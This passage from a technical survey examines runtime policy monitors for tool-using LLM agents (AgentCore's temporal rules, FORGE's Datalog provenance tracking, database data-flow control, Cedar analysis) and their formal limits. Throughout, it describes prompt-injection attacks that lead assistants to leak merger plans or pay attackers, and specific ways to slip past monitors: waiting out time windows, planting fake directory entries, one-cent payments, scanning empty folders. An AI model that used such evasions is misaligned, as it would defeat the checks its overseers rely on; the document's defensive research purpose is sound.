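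- **A change of policy.** When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the open sessions, and AWS tells developers to start a new one and send the request again. If the assistant has already read the merger plan, the repeated email then meets an empty history. The host would have to clear the model's context too, or carry the old restriction over.

Even within a session, each condition covers at most 24 hours, and AgentCore deletes older events. An agent that works on one task for several days can therefore get past Rule 2 by waiting. The windows also slide with the clock, so a rule can limit transfers in any 24 hours but not per calendar day. AWS plans to add fixed windows. AWS also requires the line `eventResource: resource` in every condition, so only events at the same gateway match. If a company put its file tools and its email tool behind separate gateways, Rule 2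 would never apply.

AWS also allows only three temporal operators per policy and 25 temporal policies per engine. The operator limit makes it harder to follow data through several steps. It matters less for prohibitions, since an author can write a separate `forbid` rule for each source of confidential text.

These quotas are AgentCore's, not the language's. A company could run Dogwood elsewhere, but AWS intends its open-source reference interpreter for experiments, not production. The company would also have to build its own reliable event log, with trusted timestamps, authenticated events and strict separation between customers. It would need to protect that log, because the arguments and results of tool calls often contain sensitive data.

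### Temporal rules on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used existing recordings, without running an agent, to measure how often rules in this logic would flag attacks and how often they would flag ordinary work. From AgentDojo they took 6,680 attacked runs and 123 benign ones, all by GPT-4o without any defence. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of the attacked runs. They also used STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful last one. STAC contains no benign runs.

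The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or a configuration. A script sorted the tools into these types by words in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer". A run was flagged if it broke at least one rule. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of the benign AgentDojo runs. That last figure comes from only 123 runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 22% to 38%.

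This is weak evidence about temporal logic, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. No AgentDojo run contains an approval, because the user writes one message at the start and never gets another turn. Every risky action therefore breaks a rule, and a plain list of risky tool names would have flagged the same runs. The effect is clearest in the banking environment, where payments are both the user's normal business and the attacker's aim. The rules there flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs.

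τ-bench is a benchmark in which simulated customers talk with a service agent that must ask permission before it changes anything. In 52.5% of the 1,980 τ-bench runs examined, the user gave permission before the agent made a change. τ-bench contains no attacks, so these runs can't show how many attacks an approval rule would catch.

Two narrower rules did use the history. One flags a payment only if the payee never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. The other flags an email only if the recipient never appeared in a contact, participant or sender field of an earlier tool result. Both closely resemble AWS's integrity rule because they check whether a value matches one from earlier in the run.

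| Environment and rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: only payments to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace: any sending or sharing without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace: only email to unknown recipients | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Checking the session history cut false alarms in banking by almost half but lost about a tenth of the detections. The benign sets are tiny (25 runs in banking), so the exact rates are unreliable, but the direction of the change is clear. Across all the models in AgentDojo's published recordings, the narrower banking rule cleared 75 of 700 benign runs that the general rule had flagged, and it never flagged a run that the general rule had passed.

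However, the narrower rules depend on text that an attacker may be able to write. Kekatos and colleagues took the runs that these rules had correctly flagged and added one line naming the attacker's account or address. When the line looked like a directory entry, or like a quoted or forwarded one, the payee rule stopped flagging 94% of its runs and the recipient rule stopped flagging 99%. An ordinary sentence with the same account number had no effect. The attack works only against the monitor, whose code treated any text formatted like a directory entry as a real one.

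The researchers then changed the rules to accept a value only from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. The planted lines no longer had any effect, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The original and repaired rules therefore perform the same on recordings without this attack, so a company that tested only on such recordings could easily deploy the weak version.

Dogwood has a similar repair built in. A condition names the tool and the output field that must contain the value, and text in an email body can't create a `response` event from another tool. But outsiders can also control some fields in genuine results. If a rule treats everyone who has emailed the user as a known contact, an attacker only has to send the planted instruction from the address where he wants the data sent. If it treats everyone who has paid the user as a known payee, he can qualify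 by transferring one cent. Policy writers therefore have to determine, for each field, who could have written the value.

The study leaves Dogwood's time limits largely untested. None of the recordings has timestamps, so the researchers tried rules with time windows only on logs they had written themselves. They also didn't test a rule like Rule 2. Because they replayed finished runs, they couldn't observe what an agent does after a refusal. It might give up or look for another way to send the data.

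## Rules about where data came from

Rule 3 forbids sending an external email that derives from confidential data if untrusted content influenced the email. A log of past events, such as the one Dogwood consults, records what happened before the email but not what contributed to it. To enforce Rule 3, a monitor needs links from each event to the events that may have influenced it, and a policy language that can follow those links through any number of steps.

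### Chains of any length

Untrusted content often influences an agent indirectly. Suppose a research agent summarizes the vendor's document, another agent turns the summary into a briefing, and Dana's assistant reads the briefing before it writes an email. The assistant never read the vendor's document, but the briefing may still contain the planted instruction.

First-order logic can describe a chain of dependencies of known length. Its formulas combine statements using "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all", where the last two range over individual items. For example, let `DependsOn(x, y)` mean that event x depends directly on event y. Then x depends on y in two steps if there is an event z such that `DependsOn(x, z)` and `DependsOn(z, y)`. *First-Order Model Checking on Generalisations of Pushdown Graphs* (2012) notes that first-order logic can define "at most n steps apart" for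 any fixed n. However, no single first-order formula defines "connected by a chain of some length", a property called reachability.

A short argument shows this for logs:

1. Number the events in a log from 1 to n, and suppose that each event depends directly only on the event two places before it.
2. Then the last event derives from event 1 exactly when n is odd.
3. A first-order formula can describe these links using only the order of the events. So if first-order logic could define reachability, it could also test whether a log has an odd number of events.
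4. It can't. *The Power of the Depth of Iteration in Defining Relations by Induction* (2015) gives the classical reason, which is that a formula with m nested quantifiers ("there is" or "for all") can't distinguish two orderings that both have more than 2^m elements.

Dogwood's `since` doesn't remove this limit, because it can be rewritten in first-order logic over an ordered log. Counting probably doesn't help either. *Arithmetic, First-Order Logic, and Counting Quantifiers* shows that first-order formulas can't express reachability in finite graphs, even if they can add numbers and count the items with a given property.

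The result has two conditions. First, one formula must work for graphs of every size. If a policy author knows that chains never exceed five steps, they can write out all five. This is risky because an attacker could plant text telling the agent to save and reread a note until the chain is too long. Second, the formula must receive only the direct links. If something else has already followed the chains, as with Cedar's ancestor lists or Rego's `graph.reachable`, the policy only has to look up the answer.

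### Rule 3 in Datalog

Datalog can follow chains of any length because its rules can refer to themselves. A rule has a conclusion on the left, then `:-` (read as "if"), then conditions separated by commas (read as "and"). With slightly different names from those that Palumbo and colleagues use, Rule 3 is:

```
Untrusted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, s), Untrusted(s).

Confidential(e) :- ConfidentialInput(e).
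Confidential(e) :- DependsOn(e, s), Confidential(s).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Untrusted(a), Confidential(a).
```

An event is untrusted if it is itself untrusted input or if it depends on an untrusted event, and the same goes for confidentiality. The engine starts from the facts it receives, adds every conclusion that the rules allow, and repeats this until nothing new appears. In the attack on Dana's assistant, the events and their most immediate links are:

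| Event | What happens | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | Dana asks for a summary of the vendor's document | |
| v2 | The assistant asks to read the document | v1 |
| v3 | The document comes back, with the planted instruction | v2 |
| v4 | The assistant asks to read the merger plan | v3 |
| v5 | The plan comes back | v4 |
| v6 | The assistant proposes an email to an outsider | v5 |

The host also supplies the facts `UntrustedInput(v3)`, `ConfidentialInput(v5)` and `ExternalSend(v6)`. The engine then derives the denial as follows:

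1. v3 is untrusted input, so `Untrusted(v3)`.
2. v4 depends on v3, so `Untrusted(v4)`.
3. v5 depends on v4, so `Untrusted(v5)`.
4. v6 depends on v5, so `Untrusted(v6)`.
5. v5 is confidential input, so `Confidential(v5)`. Since v6 depends on v5, `Confidential(v6)` follows.
6. v6 is an external email with both labels, so `Deny(v6)`.

In step 3, the company's own merger plan becomes untrusted. The label means that an outsider may have influenced which file the assistant opened, not that the plan's text is false. The payroll example has no `UntrustedInput` fact, so the engine can't derive `Untrusted` for anything and doesn't deny the email.

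OPA rejects recursive rules because their evaluation might never end, but evaluation in plain Datalog always ends. Datalog rules can't create new values, so a finite log allows only finitely many conclusions, and evaluation stops after a round that adds none. It ends even if the links form a cycle, because deriving the same fact again adds nothing. For a fixed policy, evaluation time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, for example to process text or run a classifier. A recursive rule that used such a function to build ever longer strings could run forever, so policy writers who carelessly combine recursion with outside functions lose the guarantee that evaluation ends.

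FORGE's version of Datalog also allows "not", with a restriction called stratification. No conclusion may depend on its own negation, so a rule like "x is safe if x is not safe" is illegal. To apply a rule that denies any protected call without an approval, the engine first works out all the approvals and then checks whether the call has one.

### How FORGE records influence

FORGE first circulated as PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems). *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which presents a comparable system, cites an early PCAS result in which policy compliance rose from 48% to 93% across leading models. FORGE keeps an event graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, and whose links show possible influence between them. Code wrapped around the agent's model calls and tool calls records this graph. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor looks at the action's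 backward slice, which is every event reachable by following links back from the action.

Tool results are simple because each one depends on the call that produced it. For a model's output, FORGE takes the cautious approach described for Cedar and adds a link to every message in the history that the model received, so a link means only that the output may depend on that message. The section after next examines what this kind of label copying, known as taint tracking, guarantees.

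For a single agent that keeps its whole conversation in context, the graph adds little to a log. Every earlier message may have influenced the next one, so a Dogwood rule that checks for both an untrusted read and a confidential read earlier in the session would give nearly the same decisions as the Datalog version of Rule 3. Recursion helps when an agent works from a summary of its conversation, or when several agents exchange messages. Suppose one agent reads the merger plan, and a second agent that has received nothing from the first then emails a customer. A shared log shows a confidential read before an external email, but FORGE's graph contains no path between the two, so Rule 3 allows the email.

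Palumbo and colleagues call extra links conservative because they may cause more blocking. That is true of Rule 3, but extra links may cause less blocking under a rule that requires a dependence. One of FORGE's policies for Copilot Chat, a coding agent, blocks `git push`, the command that publishes code, until a security scan has covered every recent edit. A scan covers an edit if its result depends on the edit and contains "PASS". But every scan the agent runs after an edit "may depend" on that edit, even a scan of another folder. The published rule doesn't check what the agent scanned, so if the scanner lets the agent choose the folder, the agent could scan an empty one and then push the code.

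FORGE's guarantee depends on complete mediation and faithful observation, and its documentation shows where each could fail. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and requests made through two common web libraries, but code that writes directly to a network socket bypasses it. The monitor waits until its copy of the graph includes the action's whole backward slice, which avoids the delay problem in AgentCore's log. But if an instrumented function starts parallel tasks, their messages may still be missing. The labels on the original inputs must also be correct. In the experiments, a file's path determined whether it was untrusted, so if someone had copied the vendor's document into an internal folder, Rule 3 might have treated it as trusted.

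A system could assign probabilities to labels instead of treating each one as true or false. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) turns an agent's run into a Datalog program, assigns probabilities to the starting facts and carries them through the derivation. This suits labels from a classifier, which might assign a 90% probability that a document is sensitive. The policy's author still has to decide how much risk of a leak is acceptable.

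### Blocking a leak in five trials

Palumbo and colleagues first tested FORGE with an assistant based on GPT-4.1-mini that could read classified files and send email. The user asked for a summary of a company's conflicts of interest. The file about that company contained a fake system update, with a claim of executive approval and an instruction to forward top-secret merger plans to an "external compliance auditor". Without FORGE, the assistant sent the plans in all five trials, although its prompt included an instruction not to leak data. When FORGE enforced a version of Rule 3, none of the five attacks succeeded. The assistant still tried to send external email six times, but FORGE blocked every attempt.

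The five trials, all of one attack on one small model, mainly check that the software does what the rules say, because a correct monitor blocks the email however persuasive the planted text is. They would be poor evidence for a defence that works only some of the time. The experiment doesn't show that tracking provenance was necessary, because a much simpler policy also stopped all five attacks. That policy forbids email to anyone with a lower security clearance than the assistant's, and it needs no history.

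In all five trials, the assistant completed its harmless task, which was to email a summary of an internal report to a colleague. Rule 3 restricts only external email, so these trials don't measure how much it interferes with harmless tasks.

### The cost in useful work

AgentDojo gives a better idea of the cost. Palumbo and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, five times for each configuration. They compared two policies, both written in Datalog and enforced by FORGE. The information-flow policy comes from FIDES, a system from Microsoft. It forbids any consequential call once the context contains untrusted content, and it forbids sending confidential data to destinations without clearance. The provenance policy makes exceptions for actions that can be traced to the user's request or to trusted records. In the configurations below, the agent's program also repeated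 the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence built into AgentDojo:

| Defence added to the repeated request | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

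The tool filter asks a language model to choose the tools needed for the user's request and withholds the rest.

The two FORGE policies are about equally secure in this test. Most of the attacks that still count as successful against them come from a Slack attack that AgentDojo scores as a success if the agent attempts the calls, even though FORGE refused all of them. Without these cases, the attack success rates fall to 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining successes are all hotel recommendations, which involve no tool call.

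The provenance policy lets the agent complete almost twice as many tasks as the information-flow policy does, but it still prevents about a quarter of the tasks that the agent would otherwise complete. In 485 benign runs, FORGE refused at least one action in 151 runs under the provenance policy and in 287 under the information-flow policy. None of these runs included an attack, so most of the refusals were probably unnecessary. The agent found another way to complete the task after a refusal in only 36 of the 151 runs and 10 of the 287.

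FORGE applied the FIDES policy to an ordinary agent that read everything, so the 33.2% isn't a fair measure of the complete FIDES system. That system can also hide tool results from the model, which keeps some untrusted text out of the context. The tool filter let through over three times as many attacks as the provenance policy, but it kept 11 points more benign utility and is far easier to set up. Its weakness is that an attacker may need only the tools that the user's task needs.

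FORGE interferes less with an agent's work when its rules describe procedures that the agent should follow anyway. Palumbo and colleagues tested three models on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark, with 1,968 trials with FORGE and 1,968 without. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. FORGE gives a reason when it refuses an action, so an agent that tries to cancel an ineligible booking can correct itself. In a five-agent system for studying drug side effects, FORGE stopped all 40 database queries made without a supervisor's approval. The agents then obtained the approval, and all 15 trials still ended with the right answer. The median decision took less than a millisecond in the airline tests, although the extra model calls after a refusal can take much longer.

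### What the provenance policy allows

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to read a message from the vendor and send a short reply to `billing@vendor.example`. Reading the message puts untrusted content in the assistant's context, so the information-flow policy blocks the reply. The provenance policy allows it because Dana asked for an email and named the address herself.

The policy makes this distinction argument by argument. A value is "anchored" if it appears in the user's request or comes from a trusted source, such as a list of known destinations. After the agent has read untrusted content, every destination must be anchored. The user must also have asked for the kind of action the agent is attempting, so a request to summarize a file doesn't authorize a deletion. Deciding what the user asked for can require judgment, which a later section covers.

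Dangerous actions also need an authorized target, and users don't always name one. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the file's name comes from a tool result that lists the files. The policy independently finds the largest file in that list and allows the deletion only if the agent chose the same one.

Palumbo and colleagues found two ways around this rule. After deleting the right file, the agent could list the folder again, and the next file would then count as the largest. Or it could run a search that returned only the attacker's choice, which would then be the largest file in the results. They added a rule that blocks the deletion if any listing in the context shows a different file as the largest. This prevents both workarounds, but an agent asked to delete the two largest files could presumably delete only one.

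The rules also miss some attacks. In one AgentDojo case, the user asks for the highest-rated Paris hotel below a certain price for 1 to 5 May, while the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel for the same dates. The attacker's hotel is in the trusted catalogue, and the policy has no rule for comparing prices or ratings, so it allows the booking. This happened in three runs, all without the repeated request.

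The published rules check an email's destination, the kind of action and its target, but not the body, which is a more serious gap for anyone who wants Rule 3. If the vendor's message tells the assistant to include the merger plan in its reply, the provenance policy would apparently allow it because the reply still goes to the address that Dana named. Rule 3 would block it. AgentDojo's attackers mostly want money or data sent to their own accounts, so the benchmark would rarely reveal this weakness. Some of the gain in useful work therefore comes from trusting any recipient the user names with whatever the agent has read.

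It is also unclear how well the policy would work on new tasks. Several of its rules fit AgentDojo's tools closely, including an exemption for creating calendar events, and Palumbo and colleagues report no separate test set.

### Exact provenance in a database

FORGE has to assume that the model used everything it read. A database can instead determine exactly which stored rows produced each row of a query's result, because a query in SQL, the standard database language, specifies how to compute that result. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) uses this to enforce rules on queries that agents write.

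The project is part of a larger effort at Columbia University. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the systems an agent works in should limit the damage it can do, because people won't adopt an agent that might still cause a disaster, even if its average reliability improves.

Database researchers write provenance as algebraic expressions. Suppose customer c has two orders, a for $3 and b for $4, and a query adds them up. The provenance of the $7 total is c·a + c·b. Multiplication means the query combined the rows, and addition means both combinations contributed. To save time, the database might add up the orders before looking up the customer, which gives c·(a + b). The total is the same, but row names appear four times in the first expression and three times in the second. A policy that counted these appearances could allow a query one day and block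 it the next because the database chose a different plan.

Data Flow Control avoids this by multiplying out the expression and giving the policy the list of products, here c·a and c·b. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), which presents the project's first version, takes the same approach.

A policy names the source tables, a condition on the rows that produced each result, and what to do if the condition fails. Summers gives the example of an agent that prepares tax returns. It reads a table of receipts and fills a table of business expenses, including the percentage of each cost that it wants to deduct. US law generally limits the deduction for meals to 50%, which becomes:

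```
SOURCE Receipts AS r
SINK Expenses AS e
CONSTRAINT r.cat != 'Meal' OR e.biz_use <= 50%
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

Suppose receipt 3 is for a steak dinner and the agent tries to deduct all of it. The new expense row has a percentage above 50 and its only source, receipt 3, is a meal, so both halves of the condition fail and the database doesn't insert the row. Combining the dinner with a taxi ride in one expense wouldn't help, because a condition on a plain column such as `cat` also requires all the source rows to have the same value, and these two rows have different categories.

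Ordinary database controls can't express this rule well. Access control could hide the dinner receipt, but the agent has to read every receipt to do its job. A standard check on the expenses table can't test the category, because that is stored in the other table.

### Enforcement by rewriting the query

Recording full provenance would be far too slow. Summers cites slowdowns ranging from 20% to a factor of 10,000. Data Flow Control instead rewrites the agent's query so that the database checks the policy while computing the answer. For the tax agent, the rewritten query is roughly:

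```
INSERT INTO Expenses
SELECT id, item, cost, biz_use
FROM (SELECT id, item, cost, cat,
             predictbizuse(*) AS biz_use
      FROM Receipts) AS r
WHERE biz_use <= 0.5 OR cat <> 'Meal';
```

The agent wrote everything except the last line and the extra column that line needs. When a query computes totals, the rewriting adds the policy's calculation to the same query. If the policy requires each total to draw on at least two people's receipts, the database counts the people while adding up the amounts, discards totals based on one person, and then drops the count.

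Summers measured the overhead on five database engines with TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, and found almost none on average. In more detailed tests on DuckDB alone, the overhead stayed below 10% for all but one query, which the rewriting had to restructure. These tests used a simple policy that removed no rows, but the results are still convincing for rules of this type. If a million users each set their own minimum group size, the system checks only the strictest.

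DAPLab, the Columbia research group behind the project, also tested language models as an alternative. It asked two leading models whether queries broke the meal rule, using ten queries per setting, half of them violations. The best accuracy was 50%, which GPT 5.5 reached by rejecting every query. GPT-5.2 did better in a separate test by Summers. It correctly judged 1,000 updates against a rule about which status changes are allowed, but took about a hundred times as long as the database.

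### Where exact provenance ends

The meal rule applies only to queries that read the receipts table. The agent could read the dinner receipt with one query, then insert an expense by typing the values into a second query. The rule doesn't apply to the second query because that query doesn't read any receipts. The database has no record that the values passed from the receipt through the model.

Another of Summers's rules closes this gap. It marks `Receipts` as a required source and checks that the expense and its receipt have the same ID. The database rejects typed-in values, even correct ones, because they don't come from a receipt. This is stricter than the equality checks in Dogwood, which accept a matching value wherever it came from. But the rule compares only the IDs, so an agent could select receipt 3 and attach an invented price unless the rule's author also requires the prices to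 match.

The method covers only queries in which adding data never removes a result. "Customers who have placed an order" qualifies, but "customers who have never placed an order" doesn't, because the answer depends on rows that are absent. Researchers have not agreed on how to write the provenance of such an answer, and Summers leaves these and recursive queries to future work.

Even exact provenance doesn't capture everything a result reveals. Suppose an agent may see only customer A's data and asks for the largest order in a table that A shares with customer B. If the answer is one of A's orders, only A's row produced it, so the policy allows it. But the answer also reveals that B has no larger order.

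The largest gap for agents is in tracking data from one query to the next. DAPLab says it still has to extend the system to data that moves between tool calls and across several turns of a conversation. If an agent copies receipts into a temporary table and later fills the expenses table from there, the meal rule should still apply, but the current system doesn't ensure this. It also can't follow a salary from a query result into an email that the model writes.

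A company could combine the two approaches by having the database check exactly how a query used the salary table and having FORGE treat the outcome as a fact about the tool result. An average over 2,000 salaries could then enter the assistant's context without making every later email confidential, but a query that returned one person's salary would still make those emails confidential.

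## What can be checked about a policy before it is used

Datalog can follow influence through any number of steps, as Rule 3 requires, but this expressiveness makes its policies harder to check before deployment. An engine evaluates a policy on one request and one set of facts, whereas the policy's owner wants assurance about all requests, for example that the policy never lets an outsider receive payroll data. Testing can't establish this, because the number of possible requests is unlimited and the one that leaks may not be among the tests. Software can prove such a claim for some languages, but for others no program can answer every question of this kind, even though evaluating a single request is easy.

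### Cedar: a question about every request

Suppose a company runs its own Cedar engine and gives its assistant a tool that emails a file. Two policies permit the call:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_file", resource)
when { context.input.to like "*@ourfirm.example" };

permit (principal, action == Action::"send_file", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

The first lets anyone send any file to a colleague, and the second lets people send their own files to anyone. Let *c* mean that the recipient has a company address, *o* that the sender owns the file, and *p* that the file is in the payroll folder. The policies allow the call if *c* or *o* is true. An outsider can therefore receive a payroll file if some request makes this formula true:

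(*c* or *o*) and *p* and not *c*

It is true when *o* and *p* are true and *c* is false, so Dana can send an outsider any payroll file that she owns. The company then adds a prohibition:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_file",
        resource in Folder::"payroll")
unless { context.input.to like "*@ourfirm.example" };
```

Now Cedar allows a call only if "*p* and not *c*" is false, and the formula becomes:

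(*c* or *o*) and not (*p* and not *c*) and *p* and not *c*

This contradicts itself, so no request can make it true.

Cedar's analysis gives such formulas to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. SMT solvers can also reason about data such as numbers and text, so nobody has to reduce the policies to three letters by hand. The symbolic compiler that Cutler and colleagues describe translates the policies into a formula in which the request and the entity store are unknowns. For instance, the sender is an unknown user, and `owner` is an unknown function that assigns a user to each file.

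*How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that the same method can prove that two sets of policies authorize the same requests in the same entity stores, which is useful after someone has tidied up a policy. Any difference between the two sets may also reveal a prohibition that blocks too much. For example, the new rule above stops the company from sending the salary table to its outside payroll firm, which it may need to do every month.

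Cutler and colleagues prove that the translation is sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that a proof that no bad request exists covers every possible request. Completeness means that any bad request the solver reports is real. Decidability means that a solver can in principle always settle the question, though not necessarily quickly. They call this the first such result for a non-trivial policy language and attribute it to Cedar's restrictions. Cedar has no loops, so a policy becomes a finite formula, and nested groups don't require recursion because the entity store already lists each entity's ancestors.

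An error in the translation might let the solver "prove" a false claim without any warning. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) points out that tests alone rarely catch such errors. AWS therefore proves its analyses correct in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Developers can run this kind of analysis on their own policies with the open-source toolkit announced in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*.

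The proof covers the policies but not the facts supplied to them. If someone copies the salary table into another folder, *p* is false for the copy, and its owner can send it to anyone. The proof also cannot show that the host sets the flag for Rule 2 when it should.

### Permissions that change

Cedar's analysis covers every possible entity store, but not the changes that turn one store into another. This matters if an agent has tools that share files or add people to groups. A proof that only readers can open the payroll folder doesn't rule out a sequence of tool calls that makes an outsider a reader.

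In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modeled permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and rights such as "read" in the cells. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command has a condition, such as that Dana owns the file, and can add or remove rights and create or delete rows and columns. They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before.

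They proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every such system. Since commands can keep creating rows, the table can imitate a computer with unlimited memory. Someone can design the commands so that the right leaks exactly when the imitated program halts, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

This rules out a universal leak checker for systems in which agents can create objects and pass on rights under arbitrary rules, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that whether a right can leak is decidable if no command creates anything, or if each command makes only one change to the table. A company could also avoid the problem by forbidding the agent to change access to the payroll folder.

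Another way to get an answer is to model the application with finitely many states. Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi's *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* uses conference management software as its example. A reviewer may read a paper's scores after submitting a review of it. If the chair later discovers that the reviewer has a conflict of interest, the policy still lets the reviewer read the scores. This leak isn't evident from the policy alone, because it depends on whether the application allows conflicts to change after papers are assigned.

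One method combines the policy with a model of the application's states and searches for a bad state that the policy lets users reach. For a fixed question, the search time grows polynomially with the number of states and the number of people and objects in each. The number of states can be the main obstacle, since 30 independent yes-or-no facts give about a billion states. The search can also miss a leak if the model leaves out a way for facts to change.

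### Comparing recursive policies

One Datalog policy contains another if, whatever the facts, it derives every decision that the other derives. To show that a revised policy still blocks everything the old one blocked, its author has to show that the new denials contain the old ones. Dougherty and colleagues cite a proof by Shmueli that no algorithm can decide containment for all Datalog programs. The difficulty comes from recursion and arises even when nothing changes over time.

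A program that compares two policies on ever larger sets of facts will eventually find a difference if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, because recursive rules can follow chains of any length and a longer chain might still reveal a difference. The result rules out a tool that can always tell whether any two recursive policies differ. It doesn't rule out a proof for a particular pair, and it doesn't affect enforcement, where the facts are finite and evaluating a fixed policy takes polynomial time.

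Sagiv found a stricter test, called uniform containment, that always gives an answer. Suppose an engineer wants to change how a policy defines "derives from". The old definition is:

```
Derives(x, z) :- DependsOn(x, z).
Derives(x, z) :- DependsOn(x, y), Derives(y, z).
```

The new one joins two chains instead of adding one link at a time:

```
Derives(x, z) :- DependsOn(x, z).
Derives(x, z) :- Derives(x, y), Derives(y, z).
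```

The test takes each old rule, treats its conditions as the only facts, and checks whether the new rules derive its conclusion. The first rule is the same in both versions. For the second:

1. The facts are `DependsOn(x, y)` and `Derives(y, z)`.
2. The new first rule derives `Derives(x, y)` from `DependsOn(x, y)`.
3. The new second rule joins `Derives(x, y)` and `Derives(y, z)` into `Derives(x, z)`, which is the conclusion required.

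The new definition therefore finds every chain that the old one finds, and a version of Rule 3 that uses it blocks at least as much as before. The test fails in the other direction because it starts with the facts `Derives(x, y)` and `Derives(y, z)`, and neither old rule can use them without a `DependsOn` fact. But the two definitions always give the same results when every `Derives` fact comes from the rules, as it does in practice. The test can therefore fail even when containment holds, although a pass always proves containment.

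These results are for Datalog without "not". FORGE's policies may contain "not", which makes comparison harder still. Palumbo and colleagues say policy authors can check for contradictory or redundant rules before deployment, and work out which conditions would block a sensitive action. They acknowledge that these analyses are not always complete for fully recursive policies.

### Policies that count

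Counting can make even a basic question about a policy undecidable. Ray asks whether a policy is nontrivial, meaning that it could ever block anything. A policy that can never block anything is probably a mistake, so a checking tool should warn about it. But no algorithm can detect every such policy if the language has two counters that policies can increase, decrease and test for zero.

The proof uses a classic result about Minsky machines, which are simple programs with only two counters. Each instruction either adds one to a counter, or tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts one if it isn't. Despite their simplicity, these machines can carry out any computation. Ray turns such a program into a policy as follows:

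1. The agent can repeat an action called `tick`.
2. At each tick, the monitor carries out one instruction of the program and allows the tick.
3. If the instruction would halt the program, the monitor blocks the tick instead.

The policy blocks something exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a policy is nontrivial would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A monitor can still enforce this policy easily, because it only has to run one of the program's instructions per tick.

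Ray also describes a set of policies for which a tool can always answer the question. In these policies, counters only go up, and each condition compares one counter, or one counter plus the amount in the current call, with a fixed number. Each recipient can have a separate counter if the rules treat recipients independently. The set includes spending caps, quotas and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

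Two simplifications make the analysis possible. If the cap is $5,000, every total above it has the same effect, so a tool needs to consider only the totals from $0 to $5,000 and a single "over the cap" state. Recipients also don't affect one another, so the tool needs to examine only one. Ray shows that the problem is then in PSPACE, meaning the memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the policy, though the time could still grow exponentially in the worst case.

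The undecidability result is a short argument from well-known mathematics. The PSPACE result depends on a longer proof in a single-author preprint. Ray also provides a program that checks small cases, but not a machine-checked proof.

Ordinary policies can fall outside this set. A quota that gives back a use when a call fails needs a counter that goes down. The repair suggested earlier for one-time approvals, which compares the number of transfers with the number of approvals, in effect needs one too, because each transfer lowers the number of approvals left. Such policies may still be easy to analyze, but Ray's method doesn't guarantee an answer for them.

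Dogwood's spending caps also appear to fall outside the set, because a total over the last hour drops when an old transfer leaves the window. The fixed windows that AWS plans to add would fit better. Dougherty and colleagues report that satisfiability (whether a formula can ever be true) is undecidable for first-order temporal logic, even when formulas have only two variables and each predicate describes a single item. Dogwood uses only part of such a logic, so its policies may still be analyzable, but the result suggests that a guarantee like Cedar's would require further restrictions.

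Cedar's analysis tools can't be used on a policy set with temporal conditions, according to InfoQ. An analyst could still do some of the analysis by replacing the results of those conditions with ordinary unknowns and running the solver on the rest of the policy.

This check would have revealed a mistake in AWS's investment demonstration, where separate `permit` rules let a trade go through without the adviser's approval. The solver would have found a $30,000 trade with "recent quote" true and "approved" false. It would also test impossible histories, such as one with a transfer in the last hour but none in the last day, so it would raise some false alarms. If it still found no bad request, the policy would be safe for every real history.

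### When a wider permission breaks a workflow

Companies often revise an agent's permissions, and a revision can break a task that used to work even if it only adds permissions. This can happen when calls use permissions up. In Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, an agent may delete file A and file B once each. The monitor searches its permissions in order and uses the first one that fits. Someone then extends the first permission so that it covers A as well as B:

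| Call | Old permissions: first B, then A | New permissions: first A or B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | uses the second | uses the first |
| Delete B | uses the first | denied |

The new policy has a permission for every deletion the old one allowed, so checking requests individually reveals no problem. But the old task no longer works, and the agent can now delete A twice (for example, if someone recreates the file).

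A better way of choosing which permission to use up wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose one single-use permission allows deleting A or B, and another allows deleting A or C. If the agent first deletes A, the monitor has to use up one of them before it is clear whether the agent will need to delete B or C next. Barth and Mitchell found the same problem in digital-rights licences twenty years earlier.

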